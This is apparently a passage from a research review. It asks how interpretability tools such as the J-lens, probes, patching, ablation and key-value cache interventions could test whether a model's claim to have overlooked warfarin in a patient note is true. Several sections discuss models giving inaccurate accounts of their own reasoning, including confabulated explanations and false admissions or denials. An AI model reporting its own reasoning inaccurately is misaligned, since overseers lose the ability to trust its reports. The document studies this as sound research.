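J_ℓ translates the activation into the form used in the final layer, norm rescales it, and W_U is the matrix the model itself uses to score every token in its vocabulary. Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, omits J_ℓ, and its readouts from earlier layers are often gibberish.

The lens also gives each token its own direction, called a J-lens vector. The J-space consists of weighted sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Any activation splits into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in the activations.

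For example, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the readout. When they replaced the Soccer component with an equal amount of Rugby, the model said "Rugby". They acknowledge that some link between the lens and speech follows from how they built the lens, so they also compared it with a representation obtained by other means. They recorded the model's activations when someone asked it to talk about a concept, and split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component, which typically accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation, brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

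What the model can say about a concept therefore seems to depend on a small part of its representation of that concept. The J-space also matters for reasoning that never appears in the text. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the readout but not in the text, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

In an example similar to the warfarin case, a user writes that they took Tylenol and that their pain is gone. At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the readout contains "safe" if the dose is 1,000 mg, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" if it is 8,000 mg. If "bleeding" or "dangerous" appeared in the readout just before the model approved the ibuprofen, the model's claim to have missed the risk would be hard to believe.

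### Processing outside the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also found that information outside the J-space shaped the model's output. They gave the model passages in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and spotted a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages.

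In that experiment the word "Spanish" was present in the J-space even when the model was not using it. In another, the model used information that was absent from the J-space. To continue a passage with lines of fixed width, the model has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of the line, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. This makes it less likely that the lens simply worked poorly for numbers.

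Probes and the lens can disagree about the same text. A sentence in the past tense moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, even after the researchers had removed the J-space component. Yet "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. Conversely, telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript was Python raised "python" in the lens readout but barely moved the probe for programming language.

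The J-space holds only a few unrelated things at a time. As the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words read so far, counting all the relevant layers. A patient note is much like such a list, so warfarin could drop out of the J-space within a few lines. It could still be available to the model, because attention heads can retrieve earlier activations.

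### Would the model deny a consideration it had used?

Suppose the warfarin line lowers the probability of approval from 95% to 70% through a well-practised computation outside the J-space, much as line length determines where the model breaks a line. The doctor asks whether warfarin played any part. If the model's report draws on the J-space, and nothing there reflects the effect, the model may well say no. That denial would be false, and so would the admission "I overlooked the warfarin", but the model would not be trying to deceive in either case, because it would be reporting everything available for report.

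The experiments suggest this possibility but do not demonstrate it. They show that information can affect the output from outside the J-space, and that reports depend heavily on what is inside it. But when the researchers asked about the length of a line, the number entered the J-space and the model answered correctly. So a consideration that stayed outside the J-space while the model worked may enter it once someone asks.

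Those questions were also easier than the doctor's because they were about the text. A model can work out how long a line is without knowing whether the length affected its previous output. The doctor's question contains the word "warfarin", and in the experiments, mentioning a concept was often enough to put it into the J-space. But to answer the doctor, the model would need the information that warfarin made approval less likely, and it might not represent that anywhere, even outside the J-space.

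In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on the work, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare these limits with those of human introspection. They use reportability to decide which information a person has access to, and the J-lens was built to find representations that meet the same criterion. They argue that genuine introspection in people is mostly limited to slow, step-by-step thinking, and that people often make up explanations for the rest. They suspect that the J-space is limited in a similar way, but say that this is not yet well enough documented. To support their suspicion, they cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had got the result.

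### What the lens can miss

The doctor could not conclude that the model had overlooked warfarin just because the word was missing from a readout. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, and many models split rare drug names into several tokens. With "blackmail", for instance, it found only the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension for longer words, which found "blackmail" but sometimes skipped intermediate steps and went straight to the answer.

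A J-lens readout is a list of words that doesn't show how they are related. "Warfarin", "ibuprofen" and "safe" could appear together if the model judged the combination safe, or if it judged ibuprofen safe and ignored the warfarin. Natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in free text, can express such relations, but they may confabulate. Some J-lens readouts make no sense, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, either because those layers don't yet contain anything reportable or because the lens cannot read it.

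Outside assessments are mostly favourable. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepts that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory. It regards the lens as a rough approximation of that memory that will miss some concepts and produce false positives. *J-Space* (2026) reproduced the spider readout on a small Gemma model. A forum post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports no similar success with that much older model.

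The maze experiments directly measure how much the lens can miss. Dimofte and colleagues used the lens to find positions where words about direction were prominent, and probes worked better there. But when they used the lens itself to predict which of the four directions GPT-OSS-20B would take, it was right only 26.6% of the time, almost the same as guessing. A linear probe on the same layer reached 80%. The lens could show that the model was processing directions, but not which one it would take. In the doctor's case, the lens might similarly show that the model was considering the patient's medicines, while only a probe could show whether the model had registered the blood thinner.

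### Does the model represent its own mistakes?

Finding a representation of warfarin in the activations is different from finding a representation of the model having missed it. Dehaene and Naccache recommend testing whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors, and the limits of its knowledge.

The closest result so far comes from an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the model before it was trained as an assistant. Neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. This could be a sign that the model registers its own lapse. But suppression failed in nearly every trial, so there were hardly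 any successes to compare, and the researchers have not shown that the lapse caused these words. The instruction alone might produce them, even when the model follows it.

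## How can one show that a consideration did not affect the answer?

A probe may find the warfarin in the model's activations when it made no difference to the approval, and may miss it when it did. To learn whether the line had an effect, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes. With that change written into it, the earlier formula for the effect becomes:

effect = P(approval) − P(approval | do(line := alternative))

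The "do" means the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for a note in which it happens to be different. Something has to replace the line, such as blank space, another drug or a vector of zeros, and the size of the effect depends partly on the replacement.

### Taking the line away

The simplest intervention is to delete "takes warfarin" from the note and run the model again. But this also shortens the note and shifts everything after the line, and either change could affect the answer. Substituting a drug that does not thin the blood keeps the length about the same, but the new drug may affect the answer for other reasons. The researcher can also negate the line to "does not take warfarin", which changes the fact while still mentioning the drug, though a model might treat an explicit denial as a hint that bleeding matters.

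In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) replace the content of a line with the word "REDACTED" and keep its layout. They acknowledge that this edit is not neutral either, since it signals that something is missing, and they recommend trying several edits. In one of their checks, a second model judged whether a claim followed from the evidence it cited. The average probability it gave was 0.84 with the evidence in place and between 0.18 and 0.36 without it, depending on the edit, so the measured effect of the same evidence ranged from 48 to 66 percentage points. To support a claim that a model neglected a consideration, one should show that removing it has a negligible effect under every reasonable edit.

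Blocking attention leaves the text as it is. The researcher sets the attention weights on "takes warfarin" to zero, so that no head can copy from those tokens. The researcher does this at every later position and in every layer, because blocking the line only at the verdict could miss information that an earlier layer had already copied to another position. But each head's weights must still add up to one, so the heads copy more from the rest of the note than they otherwise would.

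*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) describes a milder intervention that gives all the tokens so far equal weight in the chosen heads. In a note of 4,000 tokens, each token would get 0.025% of the weight. The heads would still copy a little information about the warfarin, and they could no longer pick out anything else.

Ablation goes further inside the model and removes the information from the activations. Amnesic probing, for example, subtracts the direction w that a probe relies on from an activation h:

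h′ = h − (w·h ÷ w·w) w

This leaves most other information intact, along with any second copy that the model stores in a different format. A cruder option is to overwrite the whole output of an attention head or an MLP with zeros, its average value, or its value on some unrelated text. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) notes that researchers generally do not consider zero a principled choice unless it is the component's normal resting value.

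Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these options on one scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the fact of interest and record a component's activation in each. If v is the value a researcher inserts, m the midpoint of the two recorded activations, and Δ the second activation minus the first, the dose is:

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the other prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for the warfarin note and 2 for the same note with a harmless drug. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which overshoots the harmless note's value. Setting it to an average of 5 is a dose of 0.5, which removes only a quarter of the difference. If that second ablation leaves the approval unchanged, the reason may be that it removed little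 of the information about warfarin.

Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement from a run in which the consideration was absent. The researcher runs the model on the note with the harmless drug, saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place in the original run. Path patching is narrower because it changes only what one component passes to one other component, as Barez and colleagues explain.

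What patching leaves uncontrolled is the rest of the network, which is still processing a note about warfarin. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the result depends on the direction of the patch. A researcher can take the information out of a normal run, or put it into a run that lacks it, and the two measurements differ by an interaction term:

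loss from taking out = gain from putting in + interaction

They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". They measured the correct name's lead over the wrong one in logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Putting one attention head's normal activation into a run without the relevant names raised the lead by 2.575 logits. Removing it from a normal run lowered the lead by only 0.294. The interaction (the second effect minus the first) was −2.281, because other parts of the network had much the same effect as the head.

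To support a claim of neglect, someone should show that patching the warfarin out changes little and that patching it into the harmless note also changes little. The two notes should be as similar as possible. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, patching in either direction ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically (correlation 0.996). With less similar pairs, the correlation fell to about 0.51.

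### How small an effect counts as none?

An invented example shows how much data a claim of "no effect" needs. A researcher collects 200 patient notes and runs the model on each one with and without the warfarin line. The verdict is the same for 186 notes. For nine, the model approves the ibuprofen only when the line is absent, and for five, only when it is present. The line therefore lowers the approval rate by (9 − 5) ÷ 200, or 2 percentage points.

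McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, looks only at the 14 pairs that differ. If the line had no effect on the approval rate, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split of 9 to 5 or more uneven would then occur 42% of the time (p ≈ 0.42). It is tempting to report that the line had no effect, but the result only means that the data are compatible with no effect. They are also compatible with quite a large one. With n pairs, of which b differ one way and c the other, the uncertainty is roughly:

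standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n ≈ 1.87 points

90% interval = 2 ± 1.645 × 1.87, or about −1.1 to 5.1 points

If the researcher had decided in advance that an effect under 5 points was negligible, these data would not rule out an effect that matters. Four times as many notes, with the same proportions, would give a narrower interval:

| Pairs | Approved only without the line | Approved only with the line | Fall in approvals | 90% interval |
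|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 5 | 2 points | −1.1 to 5.1 |
| 800 | 36 | 20 | 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 |

An equivalence test assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin, whereas an ordinary test assumes that there is no effect. Each then checks whether the data contradict its assumption. The equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, one against an effect of 5 points or more and one against an effect of −5 points or less. If each has a 5% risk of error, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between −5 and 5. The interval from the 200 pairs narrowly misses this condition, and the interval from the 800 pairs meets it.

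The results from the 800 pairs also rule out an effect of zero, so the line does change how often the model approves ibuprofen, but by less than 5 percentage points. Whether this counts as neglect depends on the margin, which someone has to choose before seeing the results. Five points is one changed verdict in 20 notes, and a hospital might find that far too many to ignore. 800 pairs would not be enough to show that the effect is below a margin of 3 points, and if the true effect is 2 points, no number of pairs would be enough to show that it is below a margin of 1 point.

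Counting changed verdicts can also miss large effects. If the model always gives its more probable answer, a line that cuts the probability of approval from 95% to 70% does not change the verdict, so there could be effects this large among the 186 unchanged pairs. The researcher can detect them by recording the probability itself. The researcher should also swap one harmless drug for another in the same notes. If that also changes a dozen of the 200 verdicts, most of the original 14 changes had little to do with warfarin.

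### From many notes to one

The doctor asked about one approval, and an average over notes can't show whether the line affected it. In the example, the five changes in one direction cancelled out part of the nine in the other. If the line had changed 50 verdicts each way, its average effect would be zero even though it had decided half the cases. Barez and colleagues therefore distinguish the effect on a single input from the average effect, and they suggest also reporting the share of inputs on which the effect exceeds a threshold. From that share, a doctor could learn how common such cases are, but not whether this patient's note is one of them.

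To test a single run, a researcher would take the exact text that preceded the verdict and compute P(approval) twice, once unchanged and once with the warfarin's influence replaced. Because the same text always produces the same probabilities, the comparison has no sampling error and needs no McNemar test. The uncertainty comes from the choice of replacement. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) took replacement activations from 15 different prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between them. For the warfarin note, a researcher could use 20 harmless drugs as replacements and report the largest effect as well as the average, since the claim that the model neglected the warfarin fails if any sensible replacement changes the probability much.

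If the model wrote a chain of thought before its verdict, the researcher can either keep that reasoning fixed or let the model write it again. Keeping it fixed leaves out any influence that passed through the reasoning. Letting the model rewrite it includes that influence, but the wording then varies by chance from run to run. The researcher therefore needs many reruns and again gets an average, this time over reruns on one patient's note.

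### Causes that leave no difference behind

All these tests assume that an effect would not have happened without its cause. Mueller notes that interpretability research has largely adopted this counterfactual theory of causation without addressing its known problems. The simplest is redundancy. For example, a mention of the anticoagulation clinic can keep the answer the same after the warfarin line is deleted. The remedy is to remove every mention at once, which requires finding them all.

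Two separate reasons can hide each other's effects in the same way. In another invented note, the patient takes warfarin and has a stomach ulcer, and the model refuses the ibuprofen. It says it refused because of the ulcer and did not take the warfarin into account. Deleting either one from the note leaves the refusal in place, and the model approves only when the researcher deletes both. Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), the term in standard usage covers causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

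But these deletions would give the same results if the warfarin had contributed nothing. The ulcer might have caused the refusal on its own, with the warfarin as a reason the model would have used only if there had been no ulcer. In that case, which is called preemption, the model's statement is true. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check whether information about warfarin was pushing the model towards refusal in the original run.

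Measuring the effect in logits can help, because probabilities near 100% have little room to rise. Suppose the ulcer alone makes refusal 99% likely, and the warfarin raises this to 99.9%. The probability changes by only 0.9 points, well within a 5-point margin, but the difference between the logits for refusal and approval grows from 4.6 to 6.9, which is a substantial effect.

A consideration can shape the whole decision without affecting the answer. Mueller recounts an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking, and ducked because of the boulder, but the boulder made no difference to whether the hiker survived, since the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, a model might see the warfarin, check the dose of ibuprofen for that reason, find it low, and approve. Without the warfarin,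 it would have approved straight away. The warfarin had no effect on the answer, but "I did not take the warfarin into account" is false as the doctor would understand it.

The researcher can test for this by raising the dose in both versions of the note. If the probability of approval then falls much further in the version where the patient takes warfarin, the model had been combining the two facts. So the warfarin line's negligible effect in the original note is good evidence that the model overlooked it only if the line also makes no difference in similar cases where it should.

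### Networks that compensate

Disabling part of the network poses a further problem, because other parts may make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found this while tracing how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Some attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Others normally do not, but take over when someone disables the first group.

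In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much backup heads can conceal the effect of removing other heads. In the intact model, "Mary" led "John" by 2.57 logits on average, and removing the three heads that do most of the copying only reduced the lead to 2.29. If the model had to choose between the two names, its probability of choosing "Mary" would fall from about 93% to 91%. Meanwhile, the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68 logits. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the researchers removed the three main heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57 logits.

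Anyone who had removed only the three main heads could have concluded that they hardly mattered. A backup is even harder to detect. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement that considers components one at a time in the intact model. They differ only once the main heads are gone, so the researchers score each candidate by how much its effect grows at that point:

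score = size of effect with the main heads removed − size of effect with them present

This method found the known backups far more reliably than methods that examine only the intact model. But it requires already knowing the main heads, and someone testing a claim that the warfarin had no effect has no such heads to start from. Testing every combination is infeasible even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups.

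Removing everything at once does not solve the problem either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads reduced the correct name's lead by 3.68 logits, while replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task reduced it by 4.75. The remaining heads increased the lead when those 26 were working and reduced it when they were not. Three of the four heads that most resembled the main ones had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working, which casts doubt on whether those three are backups. Part of the disagreement between the studies may arise because Gong and colleagues set heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted activations from other prompts.

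Self-repair occurs in more than one sentence pattern. McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer in a seven-billion-parameter model recalling facts, a later one increased its contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. They compare a head's direct contribution to the correct token's score with how much that score drops when they replace the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and the score drops by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head, so researchers can't correct for self-repair with a standard percentage.

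Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. They argue that some components oppose a signal all the time, in proportion to its strength, so when an ablation weakens the signal, the opposition weakens too. In their account, the contribution of a component r is a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that does not depend on the signal, λ is the dose, and γ_r is negative for a component that works against the signal. They tested 81 such components in four models that judged statements true or false. The contributions of 68 depended reliably on the dose, and 52 of those components were counterweights. They had selected components whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. If the account is right, a counterweight also operates in the ordinary run. One head might push hard against the ibuprofen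 because of the warfarin while another component cancels most of that push, in which case the line's small net effect would be real.

Self-repair may matter less in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads from models of different sizes until the direct loss was 0.5 logits. A model with 410 million parameters made up for the entire loss, while one with 12 billion was left with a loss of about 0.38 logits. This result also comes from the task with the two names, and today's leading models may behave differently.

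Deleting the line from the note avoids much of the difficulty, because a backup head cannot copy a word that isn't there. A convincing case that the model neglected a fact would combine edits that remove the fact from the text with interventions that test whether the model used it to reach the verdict in the original run.

### A value that did not reach the answer

Karim and colleagues used several of these methods to study a failure that looks much like overlooking a line. Their prompts assign a word to a label, such as "KEY1 = apple", and a different word to a second label, with filler text in between. At the end, the model has to give the word for KEY1. In the main experiments, the second label's word also appears 12 times in the filler. There are about 50 candidate words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

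The researchers first separated two kinds of error using the model's scores:

gate gap = best score of any candidate − best score of any other token

value gap = score of the correct word − best score of any other candidate

If the gate gap is negative, the model doesn't answer the question. If only the value gap is negative, it answers with the wrong word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct word in 20% of trials, and 64% of its errors were wrong candidates. On those errors, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with 8% for a probe on a middle layer. The correct word had apparently reached the answer position late in the computation, but the model still gave a wrong candidate.

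To find where it lost, they paired each failing prompt with one that had the same labels and words in the same positions but random filler. They then copied activations from the successful run into the failing one and measured how much of the correct word's lead came back:

restoration = (patched lead − failing lead) ÷ (successful lead − failing lead)

In an instruction-tuned version of the same model, copying the attention output of layer 33 restored 18% of the lead, while copying the output of the last MLP made matters worse (−20%). The results were similar in Gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, at 36% for attention in the last layer and −19% for the last MLP. Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention layers recover the correct word and late MLPs corrupt it. The third model, from the Llama family, fits this conclusion less well, because copying the output of its last MLP restored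 7%.

The negative figures may have another explanation. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs tend to reduce support for whichever token is currently most likely. In the successful run that token was the correct word, so the MLP output copied from it may have carried the same reduction into a run where the correct word had much less support. The MLPs would then be doing what they normally do, and the error would come mainly from the attention layers, which failed to add enough support for the correct word.

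Disabling single heads gave more direct evidence. In Gemma, disabling one head in the last layer increased the correct word's lead over its competitor by 0.51 logits, so that head had been pushing the model toward the wrong answer. Disabling another reduced the lead by 0.32.

Finally, the researchers restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The researchers had designed controls that restate something irrelevant or false in the same format, but they report results only for the true version. The improvement shows that the model can use the word when a copy is nearby, but not what the model did with the original assignment.

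If the warfarin line failed in the same way, "I did not notice the warfarin" would be false, since a probe could read it when the model gave its verdict. "I did not take the warfarin into account" would be closer to the truth, but a wrong answer does not prove it. The line that mentions "apple" might have raised that word's probability from 2% to 30%, while another word was still more likely at 60%. To show that the line had no effect, one would also have to compare the probability of "apple" in the original prompt with its probability after the line is redacted.

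## When asked what it missed, does the model look back or read the text again?

A doctor can't redact lines or patch activations, and will usually just ask the model whether it missed anything. The approval is finished by then, so the model answers by running a new computation over the note, the approval and the question. How far the doctor can trust the reply depends on what that computation draws on.

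### What remains of the earlier computation

To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, the software running a transformer stores in a key–value cache the keys and values that the attention heads have already computed for every position and layer. When the doctor's question arrives, the model computes activations only for the new tokens. Heads at the new positions compare their queries with the stored keys and copy from the stored values.

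Each stored value comes from the activation that entered its layer. For one head in layer ℓ, leaving out a rescaling step:

value at position t = W_V × (activation at position t after layer ℓ − 1)

W_V is a matrix the model learned in training. The value stored in layer 30 for the position where the verdict formed can reflect anything the first 29 layers computed there, including whatever they copied from the warfarin line. A head in layer 30 can read that value when the model answers the doctor, so the model can look back.

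But the cache omits the attention weights, so the model can't look up how much weight a head put on "warfarin" when it produced the verdict. The cache also omits the final probabilities. If approval had a probability of 70%, later positions receive the word the software picked but not the number, although the upper layers' keys and values may contain something close to it.

The doctor's question cannot change the cache, because attention heads only read from earlier tokens. Deleting the cache need not matter either, if the model rereads the same text. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that a model given its own earlier answer as part of a prompt computes the same representation as when it generated that answer. But the new activations will differ from those behind the approval if the software drops the model's chain of thought before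 the doctor's question, or if the doctor pastes the note and the approval into another model.

### Two routes to the same apology

If the model looks back, its attention heads check for any trace of a blood thinner at the positions where it computed the approval. They detect none, so the model writes that it did not take the warfarin into account.

If the model rereads the text, it infers the same sentence from what the note contains and the approval leaves out. Rereading also uses the cache, but only to recover the words and their positions, which any reader could see.

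Rereading the text and looking back give different replies when the line affected the approval but the written answer never mentioned it. Rereading then leads to a false admission that the model missed the line, while looking back could find a trace of the line's effect.

To test whether a model looks back or rereads, a researcher could have it process the note and the approval twice, once normally and once with the warfarin line blocked from reaching the verdict. The researcher would then swap the keys and values stored for the approval between the two runs and ask the doctor's question. The words are identical in both runs, so the reply should change if the model looks back and stay the same if it rereads the text.

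Nobody seems to have done this for a neglected fact, but Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues altered the cache in a similar way in *Latent Introspection* (2026). They injected a concept while the model processed an earlier turn, then removed the injection before asking about it. In one setting, this raised the probability of the answer "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%, so stored vectors can change a later report. Lederman and Mahowald caution in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that an injection can have lasting effects without the model recognising it.

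### Words put in the model's mouth

The best-known test of looking back concerns whether a model meant to say something. Many systems let a user write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

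A model could recognize that it hadn't intended the prefilled word "bread" by rereading the sentence and working out afresh what it would have said. It could also compare "bread" with what it had been about to say, which its earlier activations may still encode. To test for this second method, Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations on the sentence, before the prefilled word, and left the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for having thought of it.

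Lindsey measured how often the model called the word an accident, over 50 pairs of sentences and words. This "apology rate" fell significantly when Lindsey injected the concept in layers slightly past the middle of the network. As a control, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept to check that not just any disturbance would lower the rate. Injecting the right concept after the prefilled word, on the tokens of the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. The rate fell most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and by less in many other Claude models.

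"It was an accident" and a statement of neglect are both claims that something was absent from the earlier processing. Lindsey speculates that certain attention heads check whether the word in the reply matches what the earlier activations predicted. If so, the model disowns a word unless these heads find a match. A grounded apology for overlooking the warfarin could in principle work the same way.

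The experiment doesn't establish that the model consulted an intention. Injecting "bread" into the model's activations for the sentence changes both what the model was about to say and what it can later retrieve from that sentence. A model that recomputed its answer from the altered activations might also judge "bread" to be a natural response. Lindsey acknowledges that the model may draw on anything on a spectrum between the raw input and a finished intention. Either way, its reply depended on more than the words in the conversation.

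Other ways of asking about prefilled text make it easier for the model to answer by rereading. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is told that there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the start of its reply, and that it should look for phrasing it would not choose and abrupt changes of style. Another reader could find the same clues, so a correct verdict would not show that the model had looked back. The researchers also patched stored keys and values, which comes closer to testing whether it does.

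### A judgement stored before anyone asks

The most detailed evidence that models look back comes from reports of their confidence rather than reports of what they missed. Kumaran and colleagues studied whether a model, when asked how confident it is in an answer, works this out on the spot from the question and the answer or retrieves an assessment it made earlier.

The six researchers, all employed by Google, worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from the company. The model answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence. A line break separated the answer from the request for a rating. The model's computation at the line break could not depend on that request, because the request came later in the text.

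The activation at the line break still affected the rating. When the model had been sure of an answer, and the researchers replaced this activation with one from a question it had been unsure about, it reported less confidence. The reverse swap raised its confidence. Both shifts were larger than the disruption caused by control swaps between two equally confident cases.

The researchers then blocked attention between particular positions, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

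| Connection blocked | Ratings that changed, at the peak |
|---|---|
| From the rating to the question and answer | about 10% |
| From the rating to the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| From the rating to the line break | about 21% |
| From the line break to the answer | about 20% |

Cutting the rating off from the question and the answer did no more damage than the control, which is hard to explain if the model was rereading them. The last connection mattered in layers 22 to 28, earlier than the connection from the rating to the line break, which mattered in layers 30 to 36. So the model seems to have assessed its answer at the line break and retrieved that assessment when asked.

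The effects were partial. With a longer prompt, blocking the rating's access to the line break had no effect, and the researchers suspect that the information travelled instead through the hundred or more tokens in between. They regard retrieval as the main route, but not the only one, in the settings they studied.

When a model says it overlooked something, it matters what it retrieved. The researchers also intervened at the position where the first word of the answer forms, but this had no effect on the rating. The model was drawing on an assessment of the finished answer, and apparently not on the computation that produced it. If the same happens in the ibuprofen case, the model may store something like "this approval is doubtful" and apologise because of it. An earlier internal state would then have caused the apology, but that state would be about the quality of the answer, and the model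 might have reached it whether it had overlooked the warfarin or weighed it badly.

### When the question changes the state

Models show little sign of looking back when they give other kinds of report. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters each hold 100 conversations of ten turns. They trained probes for four states they called wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. After every turn they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9, then removed the question and the rating before the conversation continued.

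They read each probe twice, once over the response before the rating question and once just before the model gave its rating. Across all models and states, the earlier reading explained 1.0% of the variation in the ratings within conversations, and the later one explained 8.4%. The rating question itself shifted the later reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last response shifted it just as much.

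The question put the model into a different state at the start of the reply, and the rating mostly followed that state. Later tokens can't alter stored activations, so the earlier state remained available through attention, as Martorell and Bianchi note. But they found no strong evidence that the models used it.

Asking the models explicitly to look back hardly helped. When they were asked how they had felt while writing their last response, the association between their rating and the earlier probe reading rose by at most 0.05 standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe reading, and never exceeded 0.11.

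In one small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, the researchers also tested what caused the ratings. They steered the model along each probe's direction, first towards one extreme and then towards the other, at different stages of the conversation. The table gives the resulting change in the rating, in points:

| State | Steering throughout | Only before the question | Only from the question on |
|---|---|---|---|
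| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Steering before the question shifted the probe's reading over the last response by 9 to 16 times its usual standard deviation, but three of the four ratings barely changed. The focus rating did change, but steering only the last response barely changed it (0.05 points).

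This seems to conflict with the confidence experiments, where changing a state just after the answer did change the later rating. The models differ in size, and this steering test covers only one of them. While a model is still writing, an assessment of its own answer may also be more useful to it than a record of its mood. Together, the results suggest that whether a model looks back depends on what it is asked about. Nobody has shown that models store the fact that a consideration played no part, so a doctor can't assume that they retrieve it.

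### Asking before the answer exists

A report that looks back at how an answer came about shouldn't be possible before the answer exists. *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026) used this idea in a small study of two Claude models and 30 estimation problems. Each problem included a misleading figure, such as a claim that Senegal has 54 million people (the true number is about 18 million). In a single reply, the models gave an estimate and listed what had influenced it, in either order.

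When told to list anything that could bias the estimate, the models named the misleading figure in 100% of cases before estimating and 99.4% after. They did so whether or not the figure had any effect. It shifted the typical estimate by at least 15% in only 8 of the 60 combinations of model and problem, and in 7 of those the model's typical estimate equaled the misleading figure.

The wording mattered far more than the order. When the models were told to list only what had changed the estimate, the rates fell to 8.9% before and 5.0% after. These reports were somewhat selective. The models named the figure in 10 of the 24 replies where the estimate had moved towards it by at least 15%, and in 15 of the other 336.

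That selectivity may not come from looking back. Once the estimate is on the page, any reader can see that it lies close to 54 million. When the list comes first, the model has no finished estimate to look back on, and it may choose one that fits the list. The figure mattered in too few cases for the study to separate these explanations. The study does suggest that "What could you have missed?" mainly prompts a model to search the note for things people tend to miss, whereas "What did you leave out?" is at least about the case at hand.

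### Noticing a gap

If the model rereads, it has to notice that something is missing from the approval, which is harder for language models than noticing something that is there. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines or numbers deleted, and asked for the missing ones. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code.

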